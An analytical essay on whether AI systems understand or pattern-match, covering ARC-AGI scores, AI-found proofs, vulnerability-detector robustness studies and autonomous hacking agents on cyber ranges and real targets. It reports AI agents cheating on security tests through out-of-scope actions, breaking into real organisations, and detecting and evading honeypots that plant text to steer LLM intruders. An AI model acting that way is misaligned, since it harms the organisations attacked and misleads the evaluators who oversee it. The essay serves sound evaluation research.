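A score on these puzzles doesn't show how a system solved them. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and notes that every concept in the first version's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids, and it solved 13.33% of the second version's public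 puzzles. Anyone can read the rules it finds. If the understanding criterion requires an explicit grasp of why an answer is right, this program has a better claim to meeting it than a language model with a higher score.

The human scores also need careful interpretation. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, so the selection guarantees that people can solve all the remaining ones. The first version had no such filter, and a study listed in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that people scored about 64% on average across all 400 of its public evaluation puzzles. The designers also select puzzles that are hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so AI scores on a new version will start low almost by design.

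### Games without instructions

The third version tests adaptation much more directly. It puts an agent into a series of small games without telling it the rules or the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to try the actions to learn what they do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game, so an agent can finish every level and still score badly if it takes many more actions than people did.

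The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. The scores below for the three later models come from Faisal.

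| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Best in March 2026 | 0.51% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns comes from ordinary software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. An agent that keeps losing its earlier reasoning will look unable to adapt. Since a low score may be due to the software around the model, it makes more sense to ask whether the whole system adapts than whether its model does.

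GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Letting it reason for longer, at maximum rather than medium effort, raised its score in the standard set-up from 38.6% to 62.7% and, because it needed fewer moves, cut the cost by almost half. These results are hard to reconcile with blind trial and error. In its notes, the model described the games' mechanics as logical rules, using its own shorthand. For one game, it recorded the level, the position of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts.

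Those notes resemble a readable world model, but the much higher score with preserved reasoning suggests that they left out much of what the model had worked out. Zeng and colleagues made the world model explicit. Their scaffold has a language model write each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. It reached 99% on the public games without changing the model's weights, though they reran the low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs offline on a single graphics processor and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. It scored 75.56% without any training of its weights on the test games. These systems adapted successfully through context and saved notes.

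Gary Marcus, for years one of the best-known critics of language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system "explicitly creates and manipulate symbolic world models", and said that the key question was how robust that ability is. The games are small, an agent can see the whole grid, and nobody is trying to deceive it.

These scores also don't fully match Chollet's own definition. The test counts the actions an agent takes in the game but not the enormous amount of text, and perhaps the many similar games, on which its developer trained it. Chollet's formula would count at least some of that training as experience. People bring years of experience to the games too, but far less text. The results therefore show that the best agents now adapt to an unfamiliar game in as few actions as people do, but not that they needed as little experience to acquire that ability.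 Only how they adapt after training matters for the adaptation criterion, since a bank wants to know how Mole will cope with its network, not how much text Mole was trained on.

### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics test models on unfamiliar questions whose answers could not have leaked, because nobody knew them. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was shocked in March 2026 to learn that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December, more than from 1992 to 2025.

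The clearest case is Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions on n yes-or-no switches can all hold at once. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which a large body of research assumed, holds that the time must still grow exponentially with the number of switches. On 16 October, a Claude research model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. The model used 14 million tokens of output and had no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

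This rules out both exact lookup, since there was no proof to look up, and filling the gaps in a stored solution. It is also strong evidence that the model did not rely only on correlates. Mentions of the hypothesis in training papers usually come with the assumption that it is true, so a system that only continued texts in the usual way would have explained why no such method exists.

Something must have picked out promising moves with great accuracy, because guessing alone would almost never produce a proof that passed the check. If a proof takes a hundred steps and each step offers only ten plausible moves, there are 10^100 possible sequences, far too many to try in 14 million tokens, which is roughly the length of a hundred novels. This applies Newell and Simon's argument about the size of search spaces to a real result.

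Counterexamples, where a lucky hit settles the matter, are a minority of AI results, which counts against another version of the sceptic's claim, that AI is good only at finding them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

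One version of the pattern-matching objection still stands, which is that the models recombine techniques they have learned from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", though a sceptic might say they match a stored technique to a new case. He also remarked that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. If recognising where an old trick fits counts as pattern matching, then pattern matching is a large part of mathematical understanding, and a definition of autonomy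 can't treat the two as opposites.

The 3-SAT proof also shows that a result can be right without being fully understood. People accept the result because a computer has checked it, but the website that hosts the proof labels human understanding of the paper as "some parts". For now, even its publishers rely partly on a proof they don't fully understand.

Mathematics provides weaker evidence about adaptation than the games do. The rules of logic stay the same throughout a proof, and a model can test an idea repeatedly without disturbing anything. OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems, and the nine in ten that yielded no result did mathematicians no harm. A bank can't judge Mole by its best results, as mathematicians can with OpenAI's model, because one of Mole's failures might take down the payroll server.

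## Can behavioural tests tell understanding from pattern matching in security systems?

A security system, unlike a mathematical problem, has opponents who look for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a program that checks code for flaws relies on a shortcut that fails on one input in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker with a copy of the program can try 50,000 variations, will almost certainly find one that fails, and can reuse that input against every firm that bought the program.

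The events that matter most are also rare. Nearly all logins are harmless, so a program that labelled every login harmless would be almost always right but useless. General competence doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned about a rare event either, as the crashing hospital server showed.

A successful attack shows what the victim was relying on, and a perturbation test can show the same thing before an attacker does. But the attack doesn't prove that the victim understood nothing, since experienced staff sometimes type their passwords into fake login pages.

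### Flawed code and its repair

Vulnerability detectors are the easiest security systems to test this way, because a tester can edit the code they read. Suppose a function copies a visitor's name into a space with room for 64 characters without checking its length. A longer name will overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A tester can rename the variables, which leaves the flaw in place, or add a line that rejects names that don't fit, which removes it. A detector that represents the flaw should keep its verdict after the renaming and reverse it after the repair.

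In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six detectors from a public leaderboard, where the best were right about 70% of the time. The detectors did worse when the researchers rewrote the test code without changing its meaning. On 26,200 functions, half of them flawed and half the repaired versions of the same functions, the detectors' average accuracy was below chance.

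Adding rewritten code to the training data recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance when the test code had been rewritten in the same way, but lowered performance further when it had been rewritten differently. The detectors had learned to ignore one kind of rewriting without learning to detect the flaw. A tester should therefore keep the choice of rewriting secret, because a vendor who knows it can train for it.

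*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced a larger collection, PrimeVul, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on its pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Neither did better than random guessing. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025), so a detector that judges code by its general appearance will tend to give both the same verdict.

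For this reason, it's better to score whole pairs than single functions. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing models on code, sorts the results for each pair into four groups: both verdicts right, both functions called flawed, both called safe, and both verdicts wrong. A detector that flags everything gets half the functions right but none of the pairs. One that labels each function by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

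In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got results much like the two early ones in five newer models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions of the models to tell flawed functions from unrelated harmless ones, and others to tell flawed functions from their repaired forms. The results for one model, Qwen3-8B, were as follows.

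| Training data | Test data | Flawed functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and unrelated | Flawed and unrelated | 84% | 23% | 81% |
| Flawed and unrelated | Flawed and repaired | 97% | 94% | 58% |
| Flawed and repaired | Flawed and repaired | 72% | 62% | 57% |
| Flawed and repaired, with written reasoning | Flawed and repaired | 49% | 43% | 53% |

The collection contains more flawed functions than repaired ones, so flagging everything would score about 56% on the pairs. The detector flagged 94% of the repaired functions, so its output hardly depended on whether the flaw was there. A buyer who saw only the 81% would miss this and think the detector was decent. It had probably learned what code near a flaw tends to look like, which is reliance on correlates in the sense used earlier.

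The 94% may be somewhat too high. Both tests draw on the same pool of flawed functions, yet the detector flagged 84% of them in one test and 97% in the other. If Huang and colleagues split the two collections into training and test data separately, some functions in the second test may also have been in the training data. The detector would then have flagged some repaired functions because it had memorised their flawed versions. That would still be pattern matching, but the false alarm rate on unfamiliar code might be lower.

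The labels are a bigger problem. They come from changes that developers made to fix security flaws, and Huang and colleagues say only that label accuracy exceeds 50% in each of their three sources. A developer who fixes a flaw may also tidy a neighbouring function in the same change. The collection could then label two equally safe versions of that function as flawed and repaired, and no human expert could get such a pair right either. Some flaws also depend on code outside the function. The missing length check is harmless if every other part of the program checks the name first. These problems limit the score anyone can get, but they don't explain why a detector would flag nearly everything.

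Huang and colleagues also expected detectors that rely on surface features to do worse when a repair changes less text. They found this in the versions trained without written reasoning, but the correlations were below 0.1, so the size of the repair explained almost none of the detectors' errors. The pairs are much better evidence of pattern matching than these correlations.

Disguising code can also improve detection. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) attributes this to the removal of misleading cues, and a detector that already ignored those cues would not have improved. Models that reason at length did better on undisguised code but were more sensitive to disguise. Coding agents found more flaws than general-purpose models, though disguises affected them too.

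A detector's accuracy on ordinary inputs may not predict how well it withstands attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between six language models' accuracy on unaltered code and their robustness under attack. A sample of six could easily miss a moderate correlation, but a buyer would still be unwise to infer one score from the other.

Testers can also check a detector's explanations, because a detector that only has to answer "flawed" or "safe" will often be right by luck but is unlikely to guess the cause of a flaw. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that correct verdicts frequently came with flawed reasoning. It then applied 26 kinds of rewriting to simple programs to test whether sound reasoning would persist. Bad explanations are a good reason not to rely on a detector's reports, but they are weaker evidence about how it reached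 its verdicts. A model can reach the right answer by one method and describe another, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59.

Together, these studies provide good evidence that many small detectors rely heavily on surface features. They provide much less evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far larger and can run the code they examine. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a few hundred pairs with carefully checked labels would cost little and would be more informative for a buyer than another study of eight-billion-parameter models.

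### Hacking puzzles in disguise

An agent that can run programs has another way to deal with disguised code. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested such agents on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string. They took 16 Python puzzles and made 24 versions of each, including the original, that look different but can all be solved by the same method. They gave each version to 13 model set-ups, five times each, so the percentages below are based on 1,040 attempts per kind of change.

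| Change to the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Conditions that never affect the result | 95.1% |
| Functions that do nothing useful | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| A mixture of the four kinds of addition | 64.0% |
| The mixture and new names | 55.7% |
| Encrypted text and compressed code | 28.4% |

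Changing the names had almost no effect, which rules out the simplest explanation of the original scores, that the agents relied on recognising the names. The much lower scores further down are weak evidence of pattern matching, because in 97.9% of failures the agent used up its allowance of 200,000 tokens. Only 1.1% came from repeatedly submitting a wrong string. The mixture of additions also nearly doubled the number of commands the agents ran, from 4,440 to 8,776, and many of these were searches for the relevant parts of the program.

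In one successful attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 searched the padded program for functions that turn text into numbers, because the puzzle depended on them, and read the lines around each one. In a failed attempt on a compressed program, it recognised the compression but made a syntax error in its decompression script, tried several other approaches, and ran out of tokens soon after correcting the script. A person with a short deadline might fail in the same way. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly gave the models more work rather than causing errors in reasoning, and they would like the test repeated with a higher token limit.

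The high scores also need careful interpretation, because in three of the 16 puzzles the agent can get the string just by running the program, perhaps with some input. Nearly every model solved every version of these three, often without trying to undo the disguise. If we count them as always solved, they add almost 19 percentage points to every row of the table, and the success rate for compressed code on the other 13 puzzles is only about 12%. An agent with tools can therefore sometimes succeed without understanding the program, although a sensible human tester would also run the program before studying it.

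All these puzzles were public, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. Compressing a program makes its code harder to read but doesn't change the hidden string, so a model that had memorised the string could still have submitted it. Since most attempts on compressed code failed, the models had probably not memorised many of the strings. They could still have memorised the methods, because every version in a family uses the same one. Testing for that would require the other half of a perturbation test, where the program looks much the same but the flaw has moved, so the familiar method fails.

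Testing a model on recent flaws checks more directly whether it relies on memory. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can exploit known flaws, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from the previous three months' flaws. If both versions were equally hard, the gap would mean that most of the perfect score came from memory. But OpenAI built the new version because the old one had become too easy, so the new flaws may be harder. The 39.0% is more informative than the gap, because the model probably hadn't seen solutions to flaws that recent and so must have worked out how to exploit many of them from more general knowledge.

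*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports a similar level of success on challenges built from real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A captured string doesn't show how the agent got it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action as cheating. An agent that finds a forbidden way to the string may have adapted well, but it hasn't demonstrated the skill the puzzle was meant to test. Testers therefore have to read the logs as well as the scores.

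### A network with no planted flaw

A cyber range is more demanding than a puzzle because the agent has to find its way through a whole simulated network, but the designers of most ranges leave a route for it to find. The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, had a planted route of 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. An agent that recognises such a range can infer that there is a way in, as it can with a hacking puzzle.

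The institute's newest range removes most of this help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and the institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time.

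| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models can't have looked up the route, because the range was new, nobody had planned a route, and they had no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also cites the institute's report that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The models' written hypotheses may not describe how they chose their actions. But if an agent runs an experiment and the result changes what it does next, it has adapted to the network, even if its notes misdescribe its reasoning.

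This is the strongest result so far from a security test by the adaptation criterion. Whether it also shows understanding depends on what one counts as understanding. The models had to chain many steps and recover when one failed, which is hard to explain unless they kept some record of the state of the network. A sceptic could still say that each experiment followed a familiar template and that only the combination was new. Mathematicians have the same disagreement over proofs that apply an old trick in a distant field.

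Several conditions of the test limit what it shows.

- *No active defenders*: the range had automated controls, but no security team watched for the intruder or responded. The result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or cope with a defender who changed the network during the attack.
- *A head start*: a mistake in the set-up gave the models access to more internal systems than the institute intended, though no login details. They began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The next version of the range will test breaking in and moving around inside separately.
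- *A simplified network*: the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.
- *Safeguards off*: the institute tested the models without the protections that OpenAI applies in public use.

Switching off the safeguards makes the result less relevant to what a member of the public could do, but a better measure of the model's ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is the more capable model, but with safeguards on it might have looked less capable than Sol because it refused more often.

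If GPT-5.6 Sol began with the same access, its failures suggest that the range wasn't easy even with the head start. They don't show that Sol merely matches patterns while the Astra models understand. The institute says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. When a test has a pass mark, a gradual improvement in skill can appear as a jump from no successes to complete success. Similarly, a small change in a model's error rate can determine whether it finishes a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

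Twelve successes in 12 runs are also limited evidence. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this range would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. And all 12 runs took place on one network, so they provide little evidence of how the model would do on others. The institute could learn more by closing the route the model used and running it again on the same range. A model that understands the network well should look for another way in, or report that it can't find one. The institute could also rename the machines and leave the route open, to test whether the model still finds it.

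The stated aim of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is to find out whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path". The institute's blog post describes this as breaking in without human help, so "autonomously" seems to mean independently. But the test also measures adaptation, because the models had to find a route that nobody had prepared. The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, whose threshold includes carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. This wording combines adaptation and independence, and doesn't mention understanding.

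### Defenders on a different network

Researchers often use reinforcement learning to train agents to defend networks, using a single simulated network, a scripted attacker and a fixed set of inputs for each machine. Such an agent can't run on a network with more machines unless somebody redesigns its inputs.

Even on a network of the same size, the agent may have learned the wrong thing. Suppose machine 4 held the company's database throughout training, and the agent learned to restore machine 4 whenever there was an alarm. A tester could first swap two identical desktop computers, which shouldn't affect the defence, and then move the database to machine 9. An agent that had learned to protect databases would switch to restoring machine 9, while one that had learned to protect machine 4 would keep restoring it even though it was now empty.

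The developers must not retrain the agent before this test, and the tester should replace the scripted attacker. An agent that has faced only one attacker may have learned the order of that attacker's moves, and would then be unable to defend against an attacker who began somewhere else.

### Decoys for unknown intruders

Sometimes a defender runs the test without knowing what kind of intruder is taking it. A honeypot is a decoy server left open to attack so that defenders can watch what intruders do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research built to detect language-model agents. The decoy's output included text written to influence a language model, and the researchers measured how quickly the intruder responded. A script answers quickly but doesn't respond to the text's meaning, while a person can understand the text but usually takes longer to answer. An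 intruder that responds to the meaning within moments is therefore probably a language model.

In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight appeared to come from AI agents. If the method mistook one script in a million for an agent, it would produce about eight false alarms, so Reworr is right to call these eight "potential" agents. Talos Takes' *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats* reports that agent-based attack frameworks have begun to appear in real intrusions, so the proportion of agents is probably higher now.

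A defender can use a honeypot of this kind to identify what sort of intruder has arrived, but not to determine whether the intruder understands anything. A language model reveals itself by doing what the decoy's text suggests, which Curfew would never do because it can't read. A more perceptive agent might recognise the text as bait and ignore it, leaving the defender with no sign that it was a language model. The method is therefore most likely to miss the agents that best understand their situation.

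The more recent *Say Shibboleth* (2026) aims to identify the model and scaffold behind an attack. This could help a defender predict an agent's habits or connect two break-ins, but two agents with the same model and scaffold might still handle a particular network by quite different means. The paper also describes decoys that react to the intruder. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake responses that build on one another. Both are meant to keep the agent busy and away from the real target.

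Agents can also recognise decoys and leave. *Honeyval* (2026) allows for this in a test bed where a language model simulates a web application, generating its replies from a written specification. The hacking agents are normally allowed to report that they have detected a decoy and stop.

An agent that leaves a decoy may be reacting to a shallow cue, such as a server name that often appears in decoys, rather than understanding what the server is. A tester could find out by giving that name to a genuine server, and giving a decoy an ordinary name but inconsistent replies, such as a different owner for the same file each time. If the agent avoids the genuine server and trusts the decoy, it is going by the name, but if it does the reverse, it has noticed that a real machine wouldn't behave that way.

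### What a good test would need

A good test would change both superficial and substantive features of networks the agent had never encountered. Suppose Mole reaches the payroll server on one such network through a printer that stores an old password. The tester could run copies of Mole that have no memory of the first run on several variations of that network.

| Change to the network | If Mole tracks what each machine can reach | If Mole has only a habit of trying printers |
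|---|---|---|
| The printer has an unusual name | Finds it anyway | May overlook it |
| The stored password no longer works | Tries it and looks elsewhere | Keeps trying printers |
| The password is on a door-entry controller instead | Goes through the controller | Searches the printers and fails |
| No route to the payroll server remains | Reports what it tried and that it found no way in | Runs out of time or claims a success it didn't have |

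A single row would be weak evidence, because Mole might miss the controller through bad luck or find it by trying every device in turn. A habit about printers would not easily explain consistent results across many networks. A large enough set of narrow rules could still produce them, but if those rules also covered every change a determined tester could devise, the difference between rules and understanding would matter little to the bank in practice.

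The number of networks matters because serious failures are rare. If Mole worked on 300 different networks without crashing a server, the tester could be 95% confident that it would crash one on fewer than 1% of networks of the same kind. That confidence wouldn't extend to networks that an opponent chose. The bank should therefore spend part of its budget on people who look for a network where Mole fails and are allowed to use what they learned from its earlier runs.

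The test would also need defenders who react during the attack, for example by changing a password when they notice an attacker using it. Their reactions make the paired networks harder to compare, since a different result might come from the defenders' choices rather than the change to the network. A tester could run the paired versions with fixed defences first, then add live defenders.

Finally, professional testers should attempt the same networks with the same starting access and time limit. If most of them also miss the door-entry controller, Mole's failure to find it is poor evidence that Mole only matches patterns. For The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to gentic.news, but an estimate doesn't show which mistakes people would make. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's best run, which took five hours,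 with the five months that people spent on the range. Thesis9 rightly rejects this comparison because those people were building the network, not attacking it. A proper human baseline would be expensive, since a dozen professionals working for 15 hours each would charge many times the total for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which came to about $2,000 at the median cost.

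## How does each criterion judge real hacking systems?

Puzzles and cyber ranges are built for agents to attack, but three cases since 2025 involved computers that real organisations relied on. XBOW, a commercial penetration tester, looked for flaws in company websites. A group of spies used Anthropic's Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. People stepped in at different points in each case, so the four criteria lead to different verdicts.

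The first two cases were already public when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026. According to that report, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the wording as "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". The explanation was that AI systems could not reliably complete long attacks because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and needed people to help them recover from simple errors. The break-in at Hugging Face came five months later.

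### XBOW

Companies use HackerOne to invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward. In June 2025, XBOW became the first AI system to top HackerOne's US leaderboard. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* notes that the ranking measured reputation on the platform, not earnings. In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW's maker calls the system "fully autonomous", says it needs no human input, and lists the status of its nearly 1,060 submissions.

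| Outcome by June 2025 | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

According to the same post, the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security problem. That doesn't fit these figures, in which they had resolved or acknowledged about two in five. The duplicates were probably real flaws too, since somebody else had already reported them. The list covers only submissions, so it doesn't show how often XBOW attacked a site and found nothing.

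People did a fair amount of work before XBOW started on a site. They helped work out which sites HackerOne's members allowed outsiders to attack, but one company still removed XBOW for breaking its ban on automatic scanners. Engineers also built a scoring system that ranked possible targets by features such as login forms and the number of pages XBOW could reach. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, says in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that somebody has to give XBOW a web address and perhaps a password, after which "off it goes". XBOW's security team also reviewed each report before submitting it, because HackerOne requires this for automated tools.

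Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, writes on XBOW's behalf that there was "no human in the loop for any of it". That seems true of the hacking, because reviewers saw a report only after XBOW had found the flaw and shown that it could exploit it. They could stop the report but not the attack. By the independence criterion, XBOW was highly autonomous between the choice of target and the review. The review still rules out full autonomy under Mayoral-Vilches's veto rule, even though it happens after the hacking.

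XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting* describes the product more modestly, placing it under "AI-driven pentesting with human oversight", where people set the limits, review the results, handle complex edge cases and step in if needed. The two descriptions are compatible if "no human in the loop" refers to a single attack and "human oversight" to the service as a whole, but a customer who read only one would get the wrong idea.

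### Does XBOW adapt, or do its parts?

Ziegler describes XBOW as a system of thousands of short-lived agents, each with one narrow objective and no memory of what earlier agents tried. A persistent coordinator splits the assessment into hundreds of tasks, and separate validators check the results. If an agent gets stuck at step 4 of a 20-step attack, another can start fresh and may take a different path.

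This design can succeed without any agent learning from a failure. Suppose each new agent has a 5% chance of getting past some obstacle. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 99.4%, even though the hundredth agent has no more information than the first. XBOW would then have behaved like a wasp that varies her routine at random, though an observer who saw only the final result might think it had gradually worked out the answer. But if the coordinator uses the result of one task to choose the next, the system as a whole does respond to what it finds, even if no individual agent runs long enough to do so.

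Individual agents also seem to adapt within their short runs. In one of XBOW's benchmarks, an agent noticed that a site gave different error messages for different kinds of damage to an encrypted cookie. It wrote a program that used those differences to decrypt the cookie, and finished in 17.5 minutes. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an XBOW researcher, was "shocked". He had taught this attack at New York University as the hardest in a two-week unit. Since the attack is course material, though, the agent may have recognised a standard case and filled in the details.

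Ziegler reports that changing only the system's language model, to GPT-5, more than doubled its performance on both benchmarks and real targets. He thinks the architecture around the model matters as much, but gives no before-and-after comparison for it.

According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt attributes XBOW's success to checking findings with fixed rules instead of language models. For example, when an agent reports that an attacker could make a web page run code of their choosing, XBOW's validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs. Because a validator can reject an agent's false claim, nobody has to watch the agents as they work. XBOW's independence therefore depends partly on a component that neither adapts nor understands anything.

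It makes most sense to credit adaptation to the whole product, meaning the models, the coordinator and the validators, but not the company's engineers. De Moor said that when a task takes more than 100 attempts, it is a sign that the engineers need to adjust the system. XBOW can therefore pass the adaptation criterion when it handles an unfamiliar website by itself, but the engineers are partly responsible for its improvement over several months.

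### Flaws that depend on what an application is for

Critics of XBOW mostly questioned its understanding, though few used the word. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such tools find are "relatively easy to test for, and easy to programmatically confirm". Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said AI has much more trouble with loopholes in how a company works, because it has to "really understand the intent of the application".

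A shop's website might let a customer return the same pair of shoes twice and collect two refunds, even though every page does what the programmers wrote. A tester has to know what a refund is for to see that anything is wrong, and a browser check like the one above would not reveal it.

Prins applies the understanding criterion to a decision that matters, which makes his version much more useful than a general demand for understanding. But XBOW's record is only weak evidence that it fails this test. A system that reports only what its validators can confirm will report few loopholes of this kind, even if one of its agents notices the double refund. Some of XBOW's validators in 2025 used a language model, which might have been able to judge such a case, but it's hard to tell from the submissions whether the agents missed these loopholes or the validators couldn't confirm them.

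Amélie Koran, a security specialist who has worked for Walmart and the US government, described XBOW's findings as "surface material". Over 90 days, the companies that received XBOW's reports rated 885 flaws, 54 of them as critical, 242 as high severity and 589 as medium or low. These ratings don't show how hard the flaws were to find, since even an easily found flaw can expose an entire database.

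Ziegler wrote his defence in March 2026 to answer the safety report, not these critics. His main example is a 48-step attack in which XBOW turned a minor flaw into a way to read a file from a server one byte at a time. He says each step was straightforward and the difficulty lay in chaining them together. This is good evidence that XBOW could keep a long attack on course, something AI systems could not do reliably, according to the safety report. It doesn't help much with Prins's objection, because it's easy to confirm that somebody has read a forbidden file.

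Ziegler also overstates the report's claim. He says it concluded that fully autonomous attacks "aren't possible yet", but it stated only that nobody had reported one. He concedes that the report was about complete attacks, in which the intruder spreads through a network, keeps its access and takes data out, whereas XBOW "operates in a scoped pentesting context, not unconstrained attack chains". His examples are therefore evidence against the report's explanation but not against its statement. The company's own guide says, as Prins does, that people will keep a role in penetration testing because they understand business logic and context.

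XBOW clearly fails the own-goals criterion. People chose its targets, with help from a ranking they had designed, and its agents chose only how to attack them.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It broke into a few of them.

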